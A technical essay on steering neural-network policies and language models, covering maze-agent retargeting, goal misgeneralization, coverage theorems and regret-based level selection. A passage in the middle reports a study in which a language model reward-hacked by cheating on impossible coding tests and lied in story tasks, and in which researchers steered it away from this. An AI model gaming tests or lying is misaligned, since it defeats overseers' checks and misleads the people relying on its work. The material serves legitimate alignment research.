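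The first factor, $d_\pi(s)$, is the visitation distribution, which describes how often the policy visits each state. The advantage $A_\pi(s,a)$ is the extra reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ instead of choosing as its policy would. The last factor is the change in weights that makes the action more probable. Langosco's team trained the maze agents with Proximal Policy Optimization, which limits the size of each update but otherwise follows this pattern.

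A state contributes nothing to the sum if the agent never visits it or if every action there leads to the same reward. A state with 30 per cent of the visits and advantages of about 0.01 contributes less than a junction with 1 per cent of the visits and advantages of about 1.

A state also contributes less to training as the agent masters it. Suppose one of two actions leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, and the agent picks the better one with probability $p$. The gradient of expected reward with respect to the better action's logit is $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99, so a late visit to a familiar junction changes the network about 1/25 as much as an early one. Counting visits over the whole training run therefore overstates how much training the agent's usual route received.

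Language model pretraining has a similar weighting. Each context counts in proportion to how often it occurs in the training text, and the size of the prediction error replaces the advantage.

None of this fits $J$ itself. Training adjusts the outputs for activations that actually occur, and it constrains the slopes only through differences between them. If two training inputs produce activations $h_1$ and $h_2$, then

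$$z(h_2) - z(h_1) = \int_0^1 J\big(h_1 + t(h_2 - h_1)\big)\,(h_2 - h_1)\, dt$$

where $J$ is now the table of slopes at each point on the line from $h_1$ to $h_2$. Fitting both outputs fixes the average slope along that line. It says little about slopes in directions along which the training activations never varied.

In the maze, frequent visits to a square do not guarantee a trained response to every goal signal there. The agent had ample experience of its starting square, but always with cheese in the top-right zone. Training compared its outputs for different cheese positions within that zone, but never with its output for cheese at the bottom right, which is the kind of signal an operator sends to retarget the agent there. The relevant coverage is therefore the set of state and signal combinations seen in training, and a record of visited squares would not be enough to measure it.

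### How shared weights carry a response elsewhere

What happens in states that training never reached depends on how the network stores its policy. Consider a small update, with step size $\eta$, that pushes one logit in a visited state $s$ by an amount $g$. The same logit in another state $s'$ changes by about

$$\Delta z(s') \approx \eta\, g\; \nabla_\theta z(s') \cdot \nabla_\theta z(s)$$

The product on the right measures how far the two states rely on the same weights in the same way.

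A lookup table is the simplest kind of policy, with a separate row of numbers for each state. States share no weights, so the product is zero and an update to one state never affects another. If the agent has never visited a state, its row still holds the initial values. The coverage hypothesis would be exactly right for such a policy.

A convolutional network reuses each filter across the whole image. Suppose a filter detects yellow pixels with a weight of 0.2, and training on cheese in the top-right corner raises the weight to 0.6. The filter now also responds three times as strongly to cheese at the bottom left, even though no cheese appeared there during training. Channel 55 of the maze network, for example, tracks cheese in parts of the maze where the agent never saw any during training.

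A cheese detector can work the same way everywhere, but the right move towards the cheese depends on the positions of the mouse, the cheese and the walls together. Even if the cheese stays in one place, the right move may be "up" from one square and "left" from the next. The later layers have to compute this move, and training fitted them to do so only for cheese near the top-right corner. This may be why channel 55 tracks distant cheese more reliably than the later channels steer the mouse to it.

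Shared weights can also spread the wrong response. An update that makes "towards the top right" more probable in one maze makes it more probable in others, including mazes where the cheese is somewhere else. Low coverage therefore leaves $J$ unconstrained, but not necessarily small. The response may transfer well, transfer weakly or point towards a substitute goal, depending on which weights the familiar and unfamiliar inputs share.

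### From a change in logits to a change in behaviour

Equal changes in logits can still produce very unequal changes in probability. The log-odds of a behaviour with probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If an intervention raises the behaviour's logit by $\delta$ and leaves the others alone, the log-odds rise by exactly $\delta$, and the new probability is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\delta}}{1 - p + p\,e^{\delta}}$$

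The table shows what a push of +2 does from different base probabilities.

| Base probability | After a push of +2 | Gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 6.6 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 4.5 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.0 |

The absolute gain in a behaviour's probability is largest when its base probability is near 0.27 and shrinks towards both ends. The ratio of the new probability to the base probability is always largest for the least likely behaviour. Studies can therefore disagree about where a network is most controllable if one reports gains and another reports ratios, even when the intervention is equally strong on every input.

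Suppose the correct turn has a probability of 0.60 at a maze junction on the agent's usual route and 0.05 at a junction far from it. An edit that adds 2 to the turn's log-odds at both junctions raises these probabilities to 0.92 and 0.28. Mini and colleagues measured a similar gap, with scores of about 0.9 for squares on the route and less than 0.3 for squares 25 steps away. Their scores average over whole paths, so the resemblance is weak evidence, but the example shows that such a decline could occur even if the edit changed the log-odds equally everywhere.

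In the maze experiments, subtracting the cheese vector lowered the median probability of turning towards the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03, a shift of about −4.9 in log-odds, but adding the vector did almost nothing. The limited room for a rise above 0.81 is not enough to explain this asymmetry, because an equal shift upwards would have taken the probability above 0.99, an increase the team would have noticed.

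Evidence that steering acts roughly as a constant push in log-odds comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various statements, using five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about personas such as narcissism. They varied both the steering strength $m$ and the number $N$ of example answers in the prompt, then fitted

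$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\beta}$$

where $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are constants. The steering term is the same however many examples the prompt contains. Predictions for strengths left out of the fit correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. With many examples in the prompt, the probability was near its ceiling at every strength, so steering appeared to do little, as the formula predicts.

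Bigelow and colleagues conclude that a steering vector should shift behaviour regardless of the input. Their data support this only for averages, because they fitted a formula to the mean probability over many prompts. A vector that pushed half the prompts by +4 and the rest by zero could also produce a smooth average curve. The pattern also did not hold at large steering strengths, and steering had no clear effect on some other models, including Phi-4-mini.

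A comparison across task types suggests that the push itself can vary. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B away from reward hacking (scoring well in ways its developers did not intend). They computed a direction from coding runs in which the model had cheated on impossible tests, then subtracted it during new coding tasks and ordinary written requests.

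| Tasks | Strength | Hacking before | Hacking after | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4 | 27% | 2% | −2.9 |
| Written requests | 24 | 42% | 28% | −0.6 |

An intervention six times as strong produced about a fifth of the shift. Differences in base probability cannot explain this, because log-odds already account for them. The coding figure comes from only 60 runs, but even at 7 per cent, the top of its 90 per cent confidence interval, the shift would still be −1.6. The comparison shows unequal sensitivity but does not show that coverage caused it, because the two sets of tasks differ in many ways besides their similarity to the coding runs.

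In another test, Meek and colleagues had the model write short stories whose protagonist has something to lose by answering a question honestly. Steering towards the hacking direction changed the rate of lying more than steering away from it did. They suggest that the base rate of lying may be one reason. A table of shifts in log-odds would help check this and would be easy to add to most steering studies.

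### Three causes of failure

An edit can fail to send an agent to its target for at least three reasons. The edit may not create the internal signal that the real goal would produce. The later layers may not respond to that signal even when it is correct. Or they may respond normally, but a competing preference may be too strong for the edit to overcome.

Moving the real goal to the target provides a reference condition, because the network then produces the signal itself. Let $b(x)$ be the log-odds of the correct action with no goal present. An experimenter can measure two pushes from that baseline, one with the real goal at the target and one with the edit alone:

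$$\Delta_{\text{goal}} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{goal}}}{1-p_{\text{goal}}} - b(x), \qquad \Delta_{\text{edit}} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{edit}}}{1-p_{\text{edit}}} - b(x)$$

| Cause of failure | $\Delta_{\text{goal}}$ | $\Delta_{\text{edit}}$ | Follow-up test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edit writes the wrong signal | Large | Small | Copy in the whole layer's activations from a run with the real goal at the target. Control should return. |
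| Later layers do not respond | Small | Small | Check that the edited layer registers the real goal. If it does, the fault lies further on. |
| A competing preference wins | Large | Large | Remove the competitor from the input, or push harder. Behaviour should switch. |

In the last case $b(x)$ is strongly negative. If it is −6, a push of +4 raises the probability of the correct action to only 0.12, although the same push would raise a probability of 0.50 to 0.98.

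An intervention on a language model can fail because it supplies the wrong signal. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) compared ways of building a steering vector for a personality test, using the same model and layer each time. Gemma-2-9B gave the target answer 50 per cent of the time without steering, 53 per cent with a difference-of-means vector, and 97 to 99 per cent with three vectors trained for the purpose. The trained vectors' success shows that the later layers could respond and that no competing preference was too strong to overcome, so the problem was the signal supplied by the difference-of-means vector.

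In the maze, the evidence points to all three causes. Moving the real cheese gave better control than any edit, so the edits must have supplied only part of the signal. But the agent's response to real cheese also varied by location. Mini and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which predicts log-odds, to about 5,000 runs in mazes with a decision square. The regression used three distances to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese and was right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always predicting that it would.

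The agent was less likely to reach cheese that was far from the top-right corner, many steps from the decision square, or far from that square in a straight line. Straight-line distance should not matter to an agent that only takes the shortest path to the cheese. The result suggests that some of the regional failure would remain even if an edit reproduced the natural signal perfectly. It does not show whether the agent responds weakly to the cheese or is drawn strongly towards the corner.

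Removing the corner's pull would separate them, but the team had no edit that did this, since subtracting the top-right vector barely changed the agent's behaviour. They could, however, subtract the cheese vector and add the top-right vector in the same forward pass and get both effects, so a vector that weakened the corner's pull could be tested alongside retargeting. Until that test is done, the most informative measurement would be the two pushes at single junctions, which the maze paper does not report.

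Copying activations from another run can combine individually natural values into an unnatural activation. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with natural activations that fill a circle of radius $r$. Taking the first coordinate from the point $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the circle, about $1.41r$ from its centre.

In one maze experiment, researchers copied eleven channels from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, but the agent usually still went to the top right. The copied values were natural, but the other 117 channels came from a different maze. The result therefore doesn't show whether the later layers failed to respond to a correct signal or received a contradictory one. Copying the whole layer avoids the contradiction if the two runs differ only in the position of the cheese.

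### Edits outside the natural range of activations

Later layers learn to process the activations that earlier layers produce, which occupy a small part of the space of possible values. Researchers often picture that part as a curved surface, or manifold. Even when the input is familiar, an edit can push the activations off this manifold, to values that the later layers did not receive during training.

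*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, under realistic assumptions about how the model was initialized, a steered activation has zero probability of exactly matching one that some prompt could produce. The theorem does not give the distance to the nearest activation a prompt could produce, and a tiny displacement may be harmless.

Grant and colleagues tested three common kinds of intervention, comparing edited activations with the natural ones that each edit was meant to imitate. One intervention was a difference-of-means vector in Llama 3 8B, which they tested on 100 contexts. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into another. For all three interventions, the edited activations were farther from the natural ones than the natural ones were from each other, even though such methods can achieve high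 accuracy on their intended behaviour.

Some of this distance does not matter, because the next layer computes the same result with or without any displacement $u$ that satisfies $Wu = 0$, where $W$ is that layer's weight matrix. Other displacements switch on units that natural inputs leave off, as happened with the first class-B input in the small circuit. Grant and colleagues projected the edited activations back among the natural class-A ones, found that the edit no longer worked, and took this as confirmation that its effect depended on leaving the natural range. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the projected point is the average of the two class-A examples, an average that itself scores zero in this circuit.

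Their circuit also shows how such an edit can work in one context and fail in another. They added a context number and a third possible answer, C. The edited input gives the intended answer, A, when the context number is below 0.75, and C when it is above. No natural input gives C when the number is below 1, so the edit alone causes the mistake between 0.75 and 1. A test that used only context numbers below 0.75 would miss it.

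The effect of an intervention depends on its direction as well as its size. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. The seven weekdays form a loop in order, and the model's output probabilities form a similar loop. The table gives the correlation between distance along the curve of outputs and each of two measures of distance between activations.

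| Task | Distance along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

A standard steering vector moves activations in a straight line, which cuts across the loop formed by the activations for days of the week. Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations from one day to another in 50 steps, once along the loop and once along the straight line. Along the loop, probability passed smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated words were sometimes more probable than any single day. Equal steps in a fixed direction can therefore have very different effects depending on where the input's activations start. Most behaviours that operators want to steer lack the known order that makes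 the curve easy to fit in these tasks.

The team scored how unnatural a path is by adding up the distance between the steered outputs and the curve of natural ones. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), which uses the same score, describes a low value as a sign that the outputs stay plausible. A low score does not mean that the intervention reached its target, so control and naturalness need to be measured separately.

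Xu and colleagues varied the strength of an intervention and measured the log-odds of the target behaviour, which they call preference, and the log-odds of a coherent answer to the task, which they call utility. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference rose linearly at first, then flattened. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. Weight edits and steering vectors produced similarly shaped curves.

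Their explanation is that the later layers process activations less reliably the farther these are from the natural range. They write preference as

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = (\alpha_p m + \beta_p)\,D(m) + b_p$$

where $m$ is the strength and $D(m)$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the activations move away. The formula fits closely, explaining more than 95 per cent of the variation in most cases. However, it has nine adjustable numbers, counting those inside $D$, and the data are smooth curves. Xu and colleagues inferred $D$ from behaviour instead of measuring the distance directly, so ordinary saturation could account for the same bend.

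Grant and colleagues come closer to directly testing whether pushing activations outside their natural range makes interventions generalize worse. They trained a small network on artificial data, fitted interventions on one group of classes and tried them on another. Interventions that produced activations farther from natural ones in the first group were less accurate in the second, and this distance explained 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Interventions fitted only to imitate natural activations were more accurate on the second group than those fitted only to produce the right behaviour. The artificial data had only two meaningful features, so the effect may not be the same size in a language model.

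*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) argues that methods that assume linear structure tend to corrupt a large model's activations and make its text less fluent. It proposes learning the distribution of natural activations and using it to pull steered activations back toward that distribution.

Large interventions do not always cause visible damage. Meek and colleagues compared adding a vector at every token with capping, which changes only activations that pass a threshold. They expected capping to do less harm because it disturbs the model less. On the coding tasks, adding a trained vector at every token eliminated hacking in all 60 runs, and the model solved 82 per cent of the ordinary versions of the tasks, compared with 75 per cent without steering. Capping at the strictest threshold, with a separately trained vector, also eliminated hacking, but the model solved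 only 65 per cent. The confidence intervals are wide enough that neither difference from the unsteered model is clearly real.

To compare the sizes of these pushes, Meek and colleagues used the natural spread of the activations as the unit. For a displacement $\delta$, the size is

$$\|\delta\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much natural activations vary in each direction. If they vary independently with a standard deviation of 5 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a push of length 1 is a fifth of a standard deviation in the first direction and ten standard deviations in the second.

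Meek and colleagues computed $\Sigma$ from the reasoning in all 42 runs in which the model hacked. Pooling the runs can make a push look modest when it is extreme for a particular kind of input. For example, if activations had a standard deviation of 5 across all tasks but only 0.5 within one task, a push of 2 would be 0.4 standard deviations overall but 4 within that task. Measuring the spread separately in each region would show whether edits leave the natural range sooner in regions with little training coverage.

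## How much varied training a policy needs before it follows the intended goal

Comparing regions within a single trained network cannot isolate the effect of coverage, because the regions differ in many other ways. A better method is to train several networks that differ only in their training levels, then test them all on the same new levels. Several teams have done this and measured whether each agent pursues the real goal when it appears in an unfamiliar place. Their results are only indirect evidence about retargeting, because none of the teams edited the agents' activations, and an agent that responds well to real goals may still respond badly to an edit.

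### Two games, two answers

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) varied the training data for two Procgen games. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level full of obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents learned to run right, and often went straight past the coin when it was somewhere else.

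Raw success rates hide this failure, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, reports that such an agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. This was only 3.63 percentage points better than a script that only moved and jumped right, and the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava may explain the whole difference.

Langosco's team then placed the coin at random in a fraction of the training levels. Changing only 2 per cent of levels sharply reduced misgeneralization, and changing more reduced it further. Langosco and colleagues describe the 2 per cent result only as a great improvement, though later work sometimes cites it as the amount that prevents the problem. The training set already contained 100,000 different levels with a large variety of obstacles, but the agents also needed variety in the coin's position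 relative to the end of the level.

The team trained the fifteen maze-game networks mentioned earlier, each with a different-sized area in which the cheese could appear. For network $n$, the cheese was somewhere in the top-right $n \times n$ squares. Agents trained with a wider area were better at finding cheese placed anywhere in the maze. But to the team's surprise, agents still used location as a substitute for the cheese unless the training area was quite large.

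The equivalent experiment in CoinRun gave a more encouraging result. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained agents with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level. Averaged over ten training runs, these agents did well wherever the coin was placed in the level.

The layout of the two games may explain the difference. In CoinRun, an agent that runs right and grabs any nearby coin will collect most coins, because its route covers the whole length of the level. In a maze, an agent that heads for the top right and takes any nearby cheese will miss cheese at the end of a distant branch. Slightly varied training may have taught both agents much the same habit, which works throughout one game but only in part of the other. Neither team tested this explanation, and the two teams used different training algorithms and network designs.

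### When the maze agent goes for the cheese

Mini and colleagues ran a regression that used three distances to predict whether the 5×5 agent would reach the cheese, covering only mazes with cheese outside the 5×5 training area. The regression also shows how much each distance matters.

The straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner is the most informative of the three distances. Without it, accuracy falls from 82.4 to 75.9 per cent. Leaving out either of the other two, which measure how far the cheese is from the decision square, lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point.

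These figures need some care because the distances are strongly correlated. The team started with eleven measures, six of which predicted better on their own than guessing that the agent would always succeed. They computed each measure's variance inflation factor, which shows how well the other measures predict it. Values above 4 suggest a problem, and two measures of the cheese's distance from the corner had values of about 108. When measures overlap this much, a regression can give one a large negative coefficient and another a positive one without either meaning much. The team kept the three measures whose coefficients never changed sign across random subsets of the measures, and they caution against interpreting the sizes of the coefficients.

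They also fitted the same regression to the other networks, using about 550 mazes for each. The table shows the results for some of these networks. A negative coefficient means that the agent is less likely to reach the cheese as the distance grows.

| Training area | Cheese to corner, straight line | Decision square to cheese, in steps | Decision square to cheese, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
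| 3×3 | −1.94 | −0.68 | 0.00 |
| 5×5 | −1.28 | −0.35 | −0.75 |
| 8×8 | −1.83 | −0.76 | −0.61 |
| 11×11 | −1.21 | −1.10 | 0.00 |
| 14×14 | −1.39 | −0.74 | 0.15 |
| 15×15 | −1.73 | −0.66 | −0.40 |

The coefficient for distance from the corner is negative for every network from $n = 3$ to $n = 15$ and does not clearly shrink as the training area grows. Mini and colleagues left out the networks with $n = 1$ and $n = 2$, which never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares.

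Each coefficient in the table describes only how quickly success falls with distance. With wider training, an agent could reach far more cheese overall and still have the same coefficient, so the table is compatible with the improvement that Langosco's team found. The samples are also small for separating three correlated distances. Still, the consistent sign of the coefficients suggests that the corner, or something associated with it, influenced the agents even after training with cheese spread over a 15×15 area.

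### Distinguishing levels and a theorem about rare ones

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) define a distinguishing level in a way that experimenters can use. Let $V_R(\pi;\theta)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, which is the average total reward it collects under the intended goal $R$, with later rewards counting slightly less. Let $\tilde{R}$ be a substitute goal.

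A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for $\tilde{R}$ is also optimal for $R$. Training on such a level can never discourage an agent from pursuing the substitute perfectly. A level is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for $\tilde{R}$ falls short of the best possible intended return by more than $C$:

$$V_R(\pi;\theta) < \max_{\pi'} V_R(\pi';\theta) - C$$

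Suppose a share $\alpha$ of training levels is $C$-distinguishing, the rest are non-distinguishing, and the share rises to $\beta$ after deployment. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and training stops at some policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Theorem 1 states that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, at least one policy meets this standard, pursues the substitute goal perfectly after deployment, and falls short of the best intended return there by more than $\beta C$.

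The proof uses a policy that pursues the substitute in every level and does so harmfully wherever possible. This policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. Its average training loss is therefore at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance $\varepsilon$. After deployment, it loses more than $C$ on a share $\beta$ of levels.

For example, let $\alpha = 0.02$, $\varepsilon = 0.03$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $C = 0.8$. A policy that always heads for the corner can come within 0.02 of the best training return, so training may stop there. After deployment, the same policy loses more than 0.72 out of a possible 1.

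The theorem shows only that misgeneralization is possible. It also gives no way to compute a safe value of $\alpha$ before training, because nobody knows in advance how close to optimal a training run will get.

Even when $\alpha$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, a policy can ignore the intended goal in some regions. If it does so in a fraction $f$ of the distinguishing levels, its average training loss is at most $\alpha f$, so it still passes whenever $f \le \varepsilon/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, a policy could fail in 30 per cent of the distinguishing levels. These could be all the levels with cheese in one remote part of the maze, so an agent could learn the intended goal in most regions and keep the substitute there.

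The share of distinguishing levels also depends on the substitute goal. When the cheese can be anywhere in a 5×5 area, it is away from the exact corner square in about 24 levels in 25, so nearly every training level distinguishes the intended goal from "go to the corner and stay there". But an agent that goes to the top-right area first and then to any cheese nearby loses very little reward. In Langosco et al.'s experiments, each step of delay multiplied the reward by 0.999, so a ten-step detour reduced it by about 1 per cent. Training therefore gave strong evidence against the first substitute and almost none against the second, which is closer to what the 5×5 agent does.

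### Thresholds under ordinary training

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small grid games to find out how rare distinguishing levels can be before ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed distribution, fails. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001 to 10 per cent, with 0 and 100 per cent for comparison, and tested every agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

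| Game | Intended goal | Substitute goal | Distinguishing share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | About 10% |

In the third game, the agent needs a key to open each chest and is rewarded only for opening chests. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so an agent that collects every key does well. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting every key wastes time.

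Below these thresholds, agents still performed well in ordinary levels. In the distinguishing levels they reached the corner or the dish, or hoarded keys, so they had kept their skills but applied them to the wrong goal.

The first two games also help separate the three meanings of "near the training data". In Cheese in the Corner, the mouse starts at a random square, so it passes through all parts of the maze during training. When distinguishing levels are rare, it still ignores cheese in places it has often visited, so visiting a region is not enough to make an agent respond to a goal there.

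Cheese on a Dish rules out a second simple explanation. In its ordinary levels, the cheese and the dish share a random square, so the agent visits and collects rewards in every part of the maze. It still learns to go for the dish when too few levels separate the two objects. The agent fails because it lacked experience of situations in which the two goals called for different behaviour, not because of where it went or earned reward. This is good evidence for the third version of the coverage hypothesis, although only for an agent's response to real objects.

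#### What moves the threshold

The thresholds depend on how easily the network can learn each goal, as well as on the training levels. The agents see each maze as a stack of yes-or-no grids, one marking the walls, another the mouse and so on. In the main experiment, six identical grids marked the dish and only one marked the cheese, to make the dish easier to learn. When a single grid marked the dish, ordinary training on the same kind of levels coped fairly well, even with few distinguishing levels. Extra dish grids made it much more prone to failure.

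Langosco's team found a similar built-in preference. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Training had not rewarded colour over shape, but the agent chose the yellow gem 89 per cent of the time.

The length of training matters too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended ordinary training on Cheese on a Dish from 200 million to 1.5 billion steps. When 0.1 per cent of levels were distinguishing levels, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing. At lower shares, the extra training helped less. They suggest that longer training reduces $\varepsilon$, as the theorem would predict.

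Another reading is that the total amount of distinguishing experience matters as well as its share. A 0.1 per cent share of 1.5 billion steps is about 1.5 million steps in distinguishing levels, close to the 2 million in a 1 per cent share of 200 million steps. Three training runs per setting are too few to tell which reading is right.

### Success by cheese position

The same study includes maps similar to the one of retargeting success in the original maze agent, but these show how agents respond to real cheese. For each way of training an agent on Cheese in the Corner, the team took one agent and one maze, kept the walls and starting square fixed, and moved the cheese through 122 positions. They coloured each position by the agent's average return.

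Agents trained with more distinguishing levels succeeded at a larger proportion of positions. Some agents had blind spots, particular positions where they failed. But each map shows one agent in one maze, so a blind spot could come from a quirk of that training run or from the layout of the walls. Comparing these results with the retargeting results would require plotting success against distance from the corner across many mazes.

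An experimenter could use these agents to test directly whether coverage affects controllability. They would find the activations that track the cheese in agents trained with different values of $\alpha$, apply the same edit to each, and compare a map of the results with the map for real cheese. If both maps improved as $\alpha$ rose, varied training would be improving the later layers' response to the goal signal. If only the map for real cheese improved, the edit would be supplying a poor signal, which is one of the three causes of failure described earlier.

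In a further experiment, the team restricted the cheese in the distinguishing levels to a $c \times c$ area around the corner and varied $c$. They then tested the agents with cheese anywhere in the maze. After ordinary training, the agents did badly for every value of $c$.

The low scores may be due to the rarity of these levels rather than the narrow area, because ordinary training also fails with cheese placed anywhere if such levels are rare enough. Some agents trained by the method described next did learn to find cheese throughout the maze from the same restricted levels. Cheese near the corner can therefore teach an agent to seek cheese elsewhere, at least when the training method gives those levels enough weight. The random starting squares may have helped, because the agent had to approach the cheese from many directions, whereas in Langosco's mazes it always started at the bottom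 left.

### Training on levels with high regret

If distinguishing levels are rare, a training method can look for them and use them more often. The difficulty is that the designer may not know what the substitute goal is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues get round this with regret, which is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent actually gets:

$$G_R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V_R(\pi';\theta) - V_R(\pi;\theta)$$

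An agent that heads for the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when the cheese is elsewhere. Selecting levels with high regret therefore raises the share of levels that distinguish the cheese from the corner, without anyone identifying them. As the agent learns to seek the cheese, its regret in those levels falls and the method selects others.

The ideal version of this method finds a policy with the smallest worst-case regret over all possible levels. In the team's games the agent sees the whole level, so some policy is optimal, with zero regret, in every level. Under Theorem 2, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this ideal is within $\varepsilon$ of the best intended return on any mixture of levels. A mixture can be a single level, so the guarantee also rules out the failures in remote regions that ordinary training can leave.

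Practical methods only approximate this. The simpler of the two that the team tested keeps a store of 4,096 levels and works as follows.

1. It generates a batch of levels from the ordinary training distribution.
2. It runs the current agent on them and estimates its regret in each.
3. It keeps the levels with the highest regret and discards the others.
4. It trains the agent on levels drawn from the store, then updates their regret estimates.

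The second method, ACCEL, also alters copies of stored levels by adding or removing walls and moving the mouse's starting square. In the main experiments, these changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could produce many similar levels from a single stored distinguishing level.

In Cheese in the Corner, both methods succeeded when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training needed about 10 per cent. When ACCEL had exact regret values, computed by an algorithm that solves each level, it resisted misgeneralization in all three games at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

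An exact solver is rarely available, and the results were worse without one. The practical alternative is to use the agent's highest return so far in a level as the estimate of the best possible return. If the agent could open three chests in a level but has only ever opened one, the estimated regret is close to zero, and the method may discard a level that the agent handles badly. In Keys and Chests, where agents rarely score highly in distinguishing levels by chance, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

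The methods also cannot select levels that never occur. When the training distribution contained no levels that distinguish the two goals, they failed unless ACCEL could create some by altering existing levels, for example by moving the cheese. Even then, the designer must be able to give the correct reward in those unusual levels. Regret-based selection therefore allows distinguishing levels to be rarer in the training distribution, but either that distribution or the alterations must still produce some.

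The team tried a simpler method, training on the levels where the agent scores lowest, and it failed badly. The method filled its store with mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. In most settings, about 80 per cent of stored levels were impossible in this way, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary levels. The agents did not learn to solve even the ordinary levels. An impossible level has a low score but no regret, so a method that correctly measures regret ignores it.

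### Predicting generalization from the training record

A developer cannot use thresholds from three small games to predict how a different agent will behave. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies the broader problem of predicting an agent's behaviour in new environments from its training. It covers agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each tested in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

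The training of agents that pass through several stages with different goals is hard to capture with any simple measure of coverage. Two agents could meet the same levels in a different order and end up with different goals, yet a count of visits, or of levels that distinguish between goals, would be identical for both.

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) studies mathematically how many different training requirements, and how many examples of each, a developer needs to estimate the gap between performance in training and performance on the full range of requirements. More examples of one requirement cannot replace a new requirement, just as more levels with the cheese in the corner could not teach the maze agent to look elsewhere. The paper leaves open how many requirements an agent generally needs to learn the intended behaviour.

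## Policies trained to take a target as input

The maze agents had one goal, and redirecting them required an edit they had not been trained to handle. Other policies take a target as input, such as a score to achieve or a place to reach, and learn from data that contain many different targets. Theorists have proved when such a policy will achieve the requested target, based on how often the data pair each target with each state.

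### Requesting a return

In return-conditioned learning, the target is a return, the total reward over a run. The developer takes a fixed set of recorded runs, which may come from a mediocre or even random policy, and labels each step with the total reward the run collected from that point on. A network then learns to predict the recorded action from the state and this label.

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known system trained to take a target as input. It uses the same type of network as language models.

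1. The operator chooses a target return, such as 90 points, and gives it to the network with the starting state.
2. The network outputs an action, and the agent takes it.
3. The operator subtracts the reward received from the target. If the action earned 4 points, the new target is 86.
4. The network receives the new state and the new target, and the loop repeats until the run ends.

The Decision Transformer also takes the last few dozen steps as input. These steps seem to matter less than the target, because a much smaller network, RvS, is given only the current state and the target and still matches the Decision Transformer on most of a standard set of movement tasks, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

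Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a network learns from unlimited data. If $\beta$ is the policy that produced the data and $g$ is the requested return, then

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P_\beta(g \mid s, a)}{P_\beta(g \mid s)}$$

Requesting a return multiplies each action's base probability by a factor that reflects how often that return followed the action. In one example, the good action succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the bad one 1 per cent, but the good action makes up only 1 per cent of the actions in the data. A request for success then produces the good action with probability 0.5, because the request raises the log-odds of that action by 4.6, which only offsets its base log-odds of −4.6.

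### The coverage condition

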